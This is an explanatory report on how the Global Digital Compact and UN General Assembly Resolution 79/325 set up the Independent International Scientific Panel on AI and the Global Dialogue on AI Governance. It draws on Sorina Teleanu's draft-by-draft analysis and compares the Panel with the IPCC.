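# Sorina Teleanu on the UN Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

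## Who Sorina Teleanu is and how the Global Digital Compact called for the two bodies

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess research on artificial intelligence for the United Nations. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly UN meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern the technology. UN member states called for both in the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact describes the two bodies in a few lines. The General Assembly later set their rules in Resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*.

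Sorina Teleanu is Director of Knowledge at DiploFoundation (Diplo), an organisation that trains diplomats and studies digital policy. She followed the Global Digital Compact from draft to draft during the negotiations, then wrote a book about the result. According to her biography in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Parliamentary Track* (2025), she has worked in the field for more than 15 years. She advised the Romanian parliament on technology law, and from 2011 to 2016 she was Romania's alternate representative on the government committee of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses. She now works from Geneva, where she briefs diplomats, and she also teaches digital diplomacy at the College of Europe.

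### Her method and her work on the Compact

UN negotiators start from a "zero draft", the first full text, and then work through numbered revisions (Rev.1, Rev.2 and so on). Teleanu compares these clause by clause. She published her readings of two drafts of the Compact alongside the UN wording. Teleanu's *Global Digital Compact* covers the zero draft of April 2024, and Teleanu's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) covers Rev.1 of May. At a session in October 2023, before there was a draft, she talked about how hard countries find it to keep up with processes like the Compact's, according to a machine-generated summary in Digital Watch's *IGF to GDC* (2023). Digital Watch is Diplo's own reporting site.

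A set of slides from 28 May 2024, *WSIS Backgrounder* (Teleanu, 2024), shows how she works. She summarised each group of commitments in Rev.1, listed the "key changes" since the zero draft and added "reflections", most of them questions. She asked, for example, what negotiators mean by "access" and whether submarine cables are a missed opportunity. She also asked which commitments on the digital economy were truly actionable, and listed the verbs that made her doubt that they were, including "encourage", "promote" and "foster". Overall, she found some goals very specific but other commitments broad, with little or no detail on how to carry them out.

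One slide traces each theme of the Compact back to 2021. The earliest entry for AI is "promote regulation of AI". By 2023 the wording was "agile governance" of AI and other emerging technologies, and in Rev.1 it was strengthening international governance "for the benefit of humanity". The word "regulation" appears only in the first column of the AI row, though the slide includes no commentary on the row.

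The slides carry the needs that small island states had identified, and the programme in CTU's *2nd Small Island Developing States Internet Governance Forum (Part One)* lists her talk, "The Global Digital Compact – A Detailed Analysis", directly after a UN official's update on the negotiations. (CTU is the Caribbean Telecommunications Union.)

Her book, *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, came out on 8 November 2024, 47 days after the adoption. Its preface, in Diplo's *Just-in-time publication* (2024), describes how the book follows the 18-month negotiation, tracking changes across the drafts and using colour to separate fact from interpretation. The preface comes from her own organisation, so its praise is weak evidence of the book's quality, but its description of the method matches the slides. It also reports the book's findings that the number of concrete targets fell as the drafts advanced,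 and that negotiators who could not agree often reused wording settled in earlier UN texts. Both patterns are useful for reading the AI paragraphs.

### The Compact and the origin of the two bodies

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the Compact in the 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, two ambassadors led the process as "co-facilitators", the UN's term for people who run a negotiation and draft its text. The ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden held the role from October 2022, and those of Sweden and Zambia held it from October 2023. The co-facilitators held eight thematic sessions in 2023, including one on AI, and afterwards reported a "need to further a common understanding of the risks". They also noted that the Compact should fill gaps without duplicating existing forums. A new scientific panel and a new meeting on AI had to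 satisfy both demands.

Besides AI, the Compact's objectives cover internet access, the digital economy, safety and human rights online, and data governance. The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact Charting a New Era in Digital Governance* (2025) describes it as the first truly multilateral instrument to treat digital governance comprehensively. The paper adds that consensus was hard to reach and that considerable confusion remains about how the Compact fits with existing UN work.

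The Compact is also not legally binding, and neither is the Pact, which led Euronews (2024) to question whether states would carry it out. This is a serious weakness for most of the Compact, since promises to connect schools or protect data depend on what each government does at home. It matters less for the two AI bodies, because the General Assembly could create both by its own resolution, without a treaty or national laws.

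The thinking behind the two bodies came largely from another UN group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Guterres had suggested an advisory body on AI in 2020, and the policy brief on the Compact repeated the suggestion in May 2023. That October he appointed its members, who came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its interim report of December 2023, *Governing AI for Humanity*, called for an independent, expert-led process to inform policymakers about the direction of AI, perhaps every six months. The zero draft of the Compact, which came out less than four months later, used the same interval.

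The body's final report came too late to shape the negotiation much. It recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a twice-yearly policy dialogue. Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* records speakers discussing the recommendations in New York on 21 September 2024. Member states adopted the Compact the next day.

### From the zero draft to Rev.1

The provisions changed at every stage:

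| Text | Panel | Panel's reports | Meeting on AI governance | Participants in the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April 2024 | International Scientific Panel on AI | Every six months, plus early warnings | Annual global dialogue | Experts from civil society, academia, the technical community, companies and government AI safety institutes or similar offices |
| Rev.1, May 2024 | International Scientific Panel on AI and Emerging Technologies | No interval | International Contact Group, meeting annually | Government experts on AI safety and governance |
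| Rev.2, 26 June 2024 | International Scientific Panel on AI | Annual | Annual Global Dialogue | Member states, with input from others |
| Adopted text, 22 September 2024 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | No interval | Global Dialogue, no interval | Governments and all relevant stakeholders |

The zero draft was the most ambitious of the four. In paragraph 49 of the text that Teleanu annotated, the panel would assess both the risks of AI and, based on evidence, its opportunities. It would also issue reports and early warnings, help develop common assessment methods and definitions of AI, and support academic partnerships. Early warning is an unusual duty for a scientific body, and it would have required the experts to speak up between reports if they judged that something was going wrong.

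The dialogue in that draft was a meeting of specialists. Governments would attend through their AI safety institutes, the public offices that test advanced AI models, or through "equivalent offices". Britain and the United States had set up the first such institutes only in late 2023, and few other countries had one. The participants would work to make national safety frameworks compatible and promote standards on non-military AI safety, including those from the AI safety summits. Paragraph 50 left the rules of both bodies to new co-facilitators, whom the President of the General Assembly would appoint in the session beginning in September 2024.

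Rev.1 softened the zero draft's language. In the zero draft, the Compact was to "establish the foundations for international governance of AI", with the UN in a "central role". In Rev.1, it was to "advance" such governance in ways that complement other efforts, and the UN had a "vital" role in supporting and facilitating it. Paragraph 53, in the version that Teleanu read, widened the panel's subject to all emerging technologies and removed its timetable and early warnings. A panel with a broader subject and no deadline is easier to agree on, but it is also harder to hold accountable. The drafters also gave the panel the task of contributing to "mitigation measures", which would have brought it closer to giving policy advice.

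They replaced the dialogue with an International Contact Group on AI Governance. Only government experts would belong to it, and they would meet once a year alongside larger UN events. Companies, academics and civil society groups, which the UN calls "stakeholders", would no longer have seats but would support the group from outside, for instance through the AI for Good Summit, a yearly event of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency.

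### Teleanu's exchange with Renata Dwan

On 30 May 2024 Teleanu discussed Rev.1 with Renata Dwan, special adviser to the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. They spoke in Geneva at the forum of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in 2003 and 2005 whose follow-up still shapes much of the UN's digital work. An AI system produced the record of the talk, Digital Watch's *Stocktaking exercise of the Global Digital Compact process* (2024), and it contains errors. It attributes some of the moderator's words to Dwan, and its summary describes the 20-year review of WSIS as an anniversary of the "Open Source Summit". Teleanu's remarks on the AI proposals are brief but clear enough to use.

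The moderator asked both speakers what the draft lacked. Teleanu wanted more clarity on how governments would implement it and follow up on it, and more attention to what developing countries say they need. She repeated a point the ambassador of Mauritius had just made, that people were talking about AI while some places still had no electricity.

She was impatient with the complaint, common in Geneva, that the Compact would duplicate existing work. She argued that people should look at the specific proposals and ask "where exactly is that duplication?" She saw little new in the text apart from a high-level review of the Compact after two years, a process on data governance and "a lot of new things around AI". She objected that small missions would struggle with separate reviews of the Compact, of WSIS and of the UN's development goals, and that a UN commission in Geneva was already supposed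 to work on data. She raised no such objection to the AI panel or the contact group.

When Teleanu described the panel as a body "supposed to come up with this consensus around risks", Dwan corrected her, saying it was less about risk than about exchange and giving all countries access to knowledge of trends in the technology. Rev.1 is closer to Teleanu's description, since it assigned the panel "scientific risk" assessments and named scientific consensus as an aim. The task also covered opportunities, which Teleanu left out. Dwan also spoke of an "annual global dialogue", although the draft at the time had a contact group instead. Dwan may have been thinking of the zero draft or have known where the talks were heading.

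An audience member, whom Dwan addressed as an Indian colleague, was more concerned about duplication than Teleanu was. He said that UNESCO, ITU and the Secretary-General's advisory body already dealt with AI, and that his country was confused about where to be represented. He asked where the UN would house the new panel. Dwan answered that AI could not all "sit in one house", but did not say where the panel would sit.

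### Rev.2 and paragraph 56

Four weeks later, Rev.2 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, dropped the contact group. It restored an Annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but as a gathering of member states to which stakeholders could offer "inputs". It also connected the two bodies for the first time, by having the panel's reports inform the dialogue. The panel's scope returned to AI alone, and it would now report yearly and have balanced geographic representation. It would no longer work on definitions or mitigation measures. In the list of aims just before these provisions, "scientific consensus" became "scientific understanding", a much less demanding aim for a panel whose members may disagree.

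These paragraphs also follow the pattern that Diplo's preface describes. The reporting interval went from six months to none and then to a year. The Compact's third AI proposal, a global fund, had a target of 100 million US dollars in the first two drafts and no figure in Rev.2.

By the time negotiators reached a fourth revision, Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook* (2024) was attacking the whole text from the left as too friendly to markets. The provisions on the two bodies are in paragraph 56 of the adopted Compact. In its first part, member states commit to "establish" the Panel inside the UN, with experts from several disciplines and a fair balance of regions. Its members are to improve "scientific understanding" of AI by assessing the technology's effects, dangers and benefits on the basis of evidence, and to build on work that other initiatives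 and research networks are already doing. In the second part, member states commit to initiate a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, involving governments and all relevant stakeholders, in the margins of existing UN conferences and meetings.

The final wording thus gave stakeholders back a place in the meeting itself, but it dropped the yearly report, the word "annual" and the sentence that linked the Dialogue to the Panel's findings. No comment by Teleanu on this wording could be found outside her book. She asked of the digital economy commitments which verbs commit anyone to anything, and that question also applies here. "Establish" and "initiate" are firm verbs, and anyone can check whether the UN has established the Panel and initiated the Dialogue. But the wording leaves out almost everything that would show whether the UN has done so well.

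Paragraph 56 does not specify how many experts there would be, who would choose them, who would pay for their work, how often they would report, or whether governments would have to approve what they wrote, as they do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Member states also did not settle how often the Dialogue would meet or what form any outcome would take. Under paragraph 57, two new co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, were to work out all of these "terms of reference and modalities", meaning the mandate and practical rules.

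Heads of state could agree on the two bodies in September 2024 partly because they had put off these questions. Jesse and de Mooij (2025) wrote in *Ushering in a New Era of Digital Governance* that the difficult work came after the Compact's adoption, and the talks on the Panel support this. Governments were still negotiating the Panel's form and functions in May 2025, when Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) published a possible design in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*.

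## How the General Assembly negotiated the rules in 2025

The Compact left the rules of both bodies to a separate negotiation among the General Assembly's 193 member states. In November 2024 the Assembly's President, Philémon Yang, chose two ambassadors in New York to run it as co-facilitators, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They were Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain. Because co-facilitators cannot impose a text, they consult delegations, write a draft and revise it until no government objects strongly enough to block it.

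### From consultations to consensus

The two ambassadors consulted governments on 17 January and 19 February 2025, and stakeholders on 18 February. They then issued an "elements paper", which summarized ideas but did not yet propose draft language. Three weeks later they issued the zero draft. Delegations work through a text together in meetings called readings. The schedule in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists five readings of the zero draft and three of Rev.1.

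The Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority, but the co-facilitators wanted consensus, where a text passes without a vote because no state asks for one. This gives each government some power to extract concessions. Co-facilitators test for consensus with a "silence procedure", in which they circulate a text with a deadline and treat it as agreed if no delegation objects in time.

In a letter of 4 June, the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), presented Rev.2 with "bridging proposals" and announced a silence procedure for shortly after a meeting on 11 June. But on 17 June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that the Group of 77 and China (G77), a large bloc of developing countries that negotiates together, could not support the draft. The co-facilitators then wrote Rev.3 and Rev.4, and on 17 July they placed Rev.4 under silence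 until 1 p.m. the next day.

At least one government almost certainly objected, because the text changed again. The blog post *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025) reproduces the UN's document list, which includes a Rev.5 dated 1 August. No public account seems to name the objectors. The President of the Assembly submitted the final draft, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), on 18 August, and the Assembly adopted it on 26 August.

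Teleanu does not appear to have published any signed comment on these negotiations. Diplo covered them draft by draft in unsigned reports on Digital Watch and on CADE, another of its sites, using the same kind of comparison as her work on the Compact. The reports are useful but contain small errors. For example, CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* gives 2025 as the year Rev.1 set for the first Dialogue, while CADE's report on Rev.1 gives 2026.

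The provisions that governments argued about most changed as follows:

| Text | Who chooses the Panel | Panel's updates to the Assembly | Follow-up to the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Open nominations, overseen by a selection committee | None specified | Non-binding outputs |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | None specified | Co-chairs' summary |
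| Rev.1, 15 May | Independent committee of 20 appoints 40 experts | Twice a year, to a new Plenary on AI | Summary, and a declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Rev.2, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes a closed list of 40; Assembly appoints | Once a year | Summary, and a chapter in the review of the Compact |
| Rev.3, 24 June | As in Rev.2, but the list is not "closed"; at most two members per nationality | Up to twice a year | Summary, and an Assembly resolution before the review |
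| Rev.4, 17 July | As in Rev.3, but at most two members per affiliation instead | Up to twice a year | Summary, and a negotiated declaration |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | As in Rev.4, but at most two members per nationality or affiliation | Up to twice a year | Summary, and consultations on "common understandings" |

### One panel or two committees

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) described the Panel as a single group of independent experts. It also restored the duty to give "early warnings", which negotiators had removed from the Compact a year before. In the zero draft, the co-facilitators dropped this duty again and split the Panel in two.

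An Expert Committee of 20 would choose the research areas, set up working groups, appoint their chairs and oversee everything the Panel published. An Advisory Committee of 40 would "contribute to the Panel's outputs led by the Expert Committee". The Assembly would elect the advisers, eight from each of the UN's five regional groups.

The design combined a small Expert Committee, meant to work quickly, with a larger Advisory Committee, meant to give every region a share. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed the small Expert Committee as "agile". Civil society groups worried more about the Advisory Committee. In a joint letter of 4 April (ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation*, 2025), seven organisations and three individual researchers warned that it might "mediate or neutralise the substance of the Panel's outputs", and that experts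 would have little reason to work unpaid for a panel that was not truly independent.

Their argument had some merit. Although the Expert Committee had the final say, members elected by governments would have outnumbered its members two to one, and the draft did not explain what "contribute" meant. Morse and colleagues built their own proposal on this draft, drawing on lessons from nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change. Less than two weeks after they published it, the co-facilitators dropped the two committees.

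Rev.1 had one Panel of 40 members. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes two other bodies that the co-facilitators added around it. An Independent Appointment Committee would choose the Panel. Governments would meet twice a year in a Plenary on AI, a permanent subsidiary of the General Assembly, to discuss the Panel's work, give it input and decide where to hold the next Dialogue. Rev.2 dropped both bodies. Without the Plenary, governments would have no standing UN forum of their own on AI. The G77 may have regretted this, since it later listed "a strong intergovernmental framework" among its aims.

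### Who picks the members

Under Rev.1, governments would have chosen half of the Appointment Committee through the Plenary and the Secretary-General would have chosen the other half, so neither could have filled the Panel alone. Global Partners Digital called the committee an important improvement and described Rev.2 as a "clear regression" towards a state-centred process.

The criticism is only partly fair. In Rev.2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Governments could presumably accept or reject the list but not swap names on it. The Secretary-General would give "due consideration" to nominations by member states, but also to "other nominations". Outside groups did lose a committee that stood between the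 Secretary-General and the governments.

The wording changed repeatedly over the next two months. In Rev.3, the co-facilitators deleted "closed", though the list would still have exactly as many names as the Panel had seats. They also barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. In Rev.4, they removed the reference to member states' nominations and applied the two-member limit to affiliation instead of nationality, so researchers from a dozen different American or Chinese institutions could have sat on the Panel together. The final text includes both limits and, once again, "due consideration to nominations from Member States", but not the "other nominations" of Rev.2 and Rev.3.

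Some of the positions behind these changes are public. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among the group's priorities. Iran went further, declaring that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", as Rahimi-Midani reported in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (2025). Denmark, speaking for the European Union, described the Panel's scientific independence as a consistent priority of the bloc, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

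Under the resulting compromise, anyone may apply, the rules specifically mention governments' candidates, the Secretary-General chooses the members and the Assembly appoints them. Rahimi-Midani objects that the limit on nationality may exclude excellent scientists while powerful states still quietly influence appointments. That is possible, but the limit also keeps the United States and China to at most four of the 40 seats between them, leaving aside dual nationals. The Assembly's power to appoint gave governments a last chance to object. In 2026 the United States used it to request a recorded vote on the list, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

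### How independent the Panel would be

Business groups wanted to limit what the Panel could study. ICC asked for a clear statement that the Panel would do no research of its own, and questioned a clause in the zero draft about identifying "model biases". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) also wanted the Panel to build on existing research, and asked for seats for industry. From Rev.1 onwards, the Panel's task was "synthesising and analysing existing research". Rev.1 also dropped the reference to model biases and the word "capabilities", although ICC had kept that word in its own proposed wording. The loss of "capabilities" is small, because experts can hardly assess the risks of AI systems without describing what the systems can do.

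In Rev.2, the co-facilitators added that the annual report must be "non-prescriptive", so the Panel may inform policy but not recommend it. Governments also gained a chance to comment, because the Panel's co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". The resolution does not give governments a right to approve the report.

The rules on conflicts of interest became weaker and then stronger. Under the zero draft, candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated. The civil society letter asked for disclosure throughout members' time in office. The co-facilitators added this in Rev.2, but they now only "encouraged" disclosure, including at nomination. In Rev.3 they required it both at nomination and "on an ongoing basis", and the Assembly kept that requirement.

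Funding remained a weak point. In the zero draft, the co-facilitators had asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat using the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, ITU and UNESCO. From Rev.2 onwards, he was to arrange support "within existing resources", supplemented by voluntary contributions. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, note that the Office had only a handful of secure posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. Rev.3 added that donors' contributions must be public. Disclosure makes improper influence easier to spot, but the Panel may still depend on donors.

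### Stakeholders, human rights and development

Civil society, companies and academics met the negotiators twice in eight months, on 18 February and 2 April. Each meeting lasted a couple of hours, according to Rahimi-Midani. Stakeholders could also send written submissions for three weeks in February. All of this came before Rev.1, so they had no formal opportunity to comment on the drafts closest to the final text.

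Business and civil society groups both objected to the zero draft's description of the Dialogue as an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform". ICC thought this might create separate tracks for governments and everyone else, and proposed the Compact's phrase "governments and all relevant stakeholders". The civil society groups feared that governments would use an intergovernmental platform to negotiate rules for AI among themselves. The co-facilitators adopted the Compact's phrase in Rev.1.

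The main civil society objections of April and June fared unevenly:

| Objection | When | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members should disclose interests continuously | April | Required |
| The Advisory Committee's role is unclear | April | No such committee |
| The first Dialogue should not be in New York | April | Launch meeting in New York in 2025, but first full Dialogue in Geneva in 2026 |
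| Human rights should be the foundation of both bodies | April | One of the Dialogue's seven topics; absent from the Panel's mandate |
| Both bodies need links to the UN's human rights office and reviews | April and June | None |
| Stakeholders should have a broader role in selecting the Panel | June | Open call, but only member states' nominations get "due consideration" |
| Limiting the scope to non-military AI may exclude systems with both civilian and military uses | June | Limit kept and made more explicit |
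| Governments should not negotiate outcomes alone | April and June | Governments consult each other, taking stakeholders' contributions into account |

Human rights fared better than the table may suggest, since the signatories had counted just one mention of them in the zero draft. The final list of topics includes the "protection and promotion" of human rights and, separately, human oversight of AI that complies with international law. But it does not mention the uses that worried the signatories, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. Global Partners Digital also complained that Rev.2 reduced stakeholders' part in the Dialogue to a single plenary segment, and the Assembly adopted that format almost unchanged.

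Stakeholders also lost a channel to the Panel, though this drew less attention. Under the zero draft, the Dialogue's co-chairs would have passed participants' suggestions to the Panel. ICC had welcomed this as a way for the two bodies to work in tandem, but Rev.2 and all later versions omit the provision. As a result, governments can tell the Panel what they think in the Assembly, but companies and civil society groups have no equivalent channel. The Panel may still consult outside experts informally.

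The G77 cared most about help for developing countries, including help with writing their own AI policies and laws. After refusing Rev.2, it gained a good deal of text in Rev.3. The Dialogue's second topic went from just "capacity gaps" to about 40 words covering access to AI applications, powerful computers and the skills to use them. The co-facilitators also added open-source AI as a topic and a paragraph on help from UN agencies.

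Rev.4 weakened the new paragraph. Under Rev.3 the Assembly "decides" that the two bodies "shall contribute" to the agencies' work on capacity-building. Under Rev.4 it "stresses" that they "will contribute" and "encourages" the agencies to take notice. In a UN resolution "decides" is the firmer verb, although CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* treats the new wording as stronger. "Encourage" was also among the verbs that made Teleanu doubt the Compact's economic commitments. The agencies have to act within existing resources, so the G77 got recognition of the need but no new money.

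### Paragraph 8 and the outcome of the Dialogue

The last big dispute was over whether the Dialogue should lead to anything governments had agreed on. Under the zero draft, it would produce only a co-chairs' summary. Under Rev.1, before each Dialogue meeting in New York, the co-chairs would hold consultations on a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt. In Rev.2, the co-facilitators replaced this with "a substantive chapter on AI governance" in the Compact's high-level review, due in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

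The plans for follow-up were most ambitious in Rev.3. Paragraph 8 called for two new co-facilitators to lead "consultations on a Resolution on AI governance to be adopted prior to" the review, taking into account the summaries of the 2026 and 2027 Dialogues. A General Assembly resolution would not have been legally binding, but it would have recorded a position of the UN's whole membership on governing AI. UN negotiators like to reuse agreed wording, so it could have shaped many later texts.

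CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes the idea as contentious but does not say who opposed it. The G77 wanted "a clear outcome for the dialogue", so the resistance probably came mainly from outside that group.

Rev.4 of the United Nations text changed paragraph 8 to provide for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration reflecting common understandings on priority areas". "Negotiations" is a stronger word than "consultations", but the product was weaker because the declaration would serve as "an input" to the review and the Assembly no longer had to adopt anything beforehand. Stakeholders could endorse the declaration, which is unusual for a text that governments negotiate.

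Even this proposal did not win consensus. The resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted omits the declaration, along with the chance for stakeholders to endorse it. Under paragraph 8, the two co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will instead consult governments, with the aim that they "agree on common understandings on priority areas".

The change from Rev.3 removed the only document the process was guaranteed to produce. Governments may still write down what they agree on in 2027, but they can comply with paragraph 8 simply by meeting, even if they agree on very little. By making the change, the co-facilitators probably saved the consensus, and with it the launch of both bodies, neither of which depended on a later resolution. The weaker wording also suited some stakeholders. ICC had argued that a Dialogue with non-binding outcomes could concentrate on exchanging experience without "becoming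 drawn into negotiations over wording of text", and the civil society groups had opposed outcomes negotiated by governments. However, as Global Partners Digital notes, the yearly summaries have less political weight because governments do not negotiate them.

On 26 August the G77 joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility "should not be misconstrued as a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". The United States also let the text pass without a vote, though at the same meeting it requested a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against.

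## What the Panel can deliver, compared with the IPCC

Resolution 79/325 gave the Panel a narrow job. Its 40 members combine existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI into one report a year, which must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. They may also write thematic briefs when they think one is necessary.

The briefs let the Panel react to events between annual reports. Negotiators twice removed "early warnings" from its duties, yet the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel calls it an "early-warning system". The members can issue early warnings if they choose, but the resolution does not require them to.

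### The Panel's rules and limits

The Secretary-General picks the Panel's members and the Assembly appoints them, with at most two per nationality or affiliation. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

Members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the UN General Assembly did not decide who should check the disclosures, whether to publish them, or when a member should withdraw from a discussion. It also did not give the Panel a budget, so the secretariat depends on existing UN resources and on voluntary contributions, which may come from governments, companies, and foundations.

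The Panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. It also has no right to demand data from companies, although developers hold much of the evidence about the most advanced systems. Military AI is outside its scope, and the members have read that exclusion broadly. The Panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, also leaves out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain.

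The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel during the review of the Compact, in the session that begins in September 2027, about halfway through the first members' term.

### How the IPCC works

Teleanu does not appear to have published a comparison of the Panel with the IPCC under her own name. People close to the UN process have written two detailed ones. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a 2025 paper for the UN University by Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, compares several scientific bodies. The paper praises the choice of an independent panel, but Velasco has a stake in that choice as head of AI policy at the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies,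 which coordinates the Panel's secretariat.

The IPCC dates from 1988 and has 195 member governments. They help define the questions for each assessment and nominate experts. The experts assess the published research and write the report, while other scientists and governments review the drafts. Government delegates then approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short version for officials, line by line. A full cycle takes six to seven years. An assessment takes hundreds of people, as the German research institute SWP (2025) notes, so the 14 experts that Velasco and colleagues list for the IPCC in a table cannot be the number of authors.

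Line-by-line approval is slow, and it lets governments soften what scientists wrote. Oweke says it has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. But a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it later. Velasco and colleagues credit the IPCC's assessments with making the UN climate convention negotiations possible and providing the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement.

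The UN's biodiversity panel, IPBES, has a similar design. Governments approve its summaries too, but its assessments take about three years. It draws on Indigenous and local knowledge as well as published science.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, produced outside the UN system, resembles the Panel more closely than the IPCC does. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024), involved 75 experts, who had full discretion over its content. The first full edition, of January 2025, involved 100. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, an advisory panel from 30 countries, the European Union, the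 OECD and the UN advises the chair. Like the Panel, the report makes no policy recommendations.

The safety reports concentrate on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the Panel also covers benefits, farming, schools and languages, and answers to all 193 UN members. But the two projects overlap, and Bengio now co-chairs the Panel as well. The Panel's central idea is an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Its members cite the 2026 safety report for this idea.

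| | The Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 members, whom the Assembly appoints | Hundreds of people, with governments nominating experts | About 100 experts under one chair |
| Final say on the text | The members | Governments, for the summary | The chair and experts |
| Cycle | One year | Six to seven years | About one year |
| Review of drafts | No outside review required | Outside scientists and governments | Advisory panel of countries and organisations |
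| Treaty process that receives it | None | UN climate convention | None |

### Speed, scrutiny and government ownership

Before the Compact was adopted, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, proposed that the UN run a slow, broad assessment with deep involvement by governments, as at the IPCC, while a separate body reported every year on the risks of advanced AI. Carnegie warned that a UN process led purely by scientists might dilute the content on risks without gaining the political legitimacy that governments can give. The Assembly nevertheless chose something close to a purely scientist-led process.

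The Panel gains independence because no government can block a finding or bargain over its wording. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the Panel so they could provide administrative guidance, while the richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. But governments also have less ownership of the Panel's reports, and can more easily ignore them because they have not approved them.

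Governments may reject an assessment even if its science is rigorous. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008, but the United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected it. The UN's committee on atomic radiation, created in 1955, has become influential by keeping to scientific evaluation and leaving regulation to others. It has two advantages over the Panel: the regular UN budget pays for it, and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings to set safety standards.

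The Panel has no such users waiting for its work. It presents its report to the Dialogue, which cannot make binding rules, and there is no global AI treaty for it to inform. This may change, since the IPCC was also created before the climate convention, which governments adopted four years later, in 1992.

A less visible difference is who sets the procedures. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, decisions and how reports are prepared. Oweke argues that the Assembly left the Panel's working methods vague because governments could not agree on them. The Panel's members could therefore write their own, but outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether their process was sound.

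### Members, vote and first meetings

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General's list had 19 women and 21 men, from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States reached the limit of two members.

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's experts by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members cast no vote. The United States objected to the Panel itself, calling it an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* gives no reason for Paraguay's vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

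The vote showed broad support, but American opposition is a practical problem. The Panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and American companies build many of the systems the Panel has to assess. Two Americans still serve on the Panel, since members do not represent their governments.

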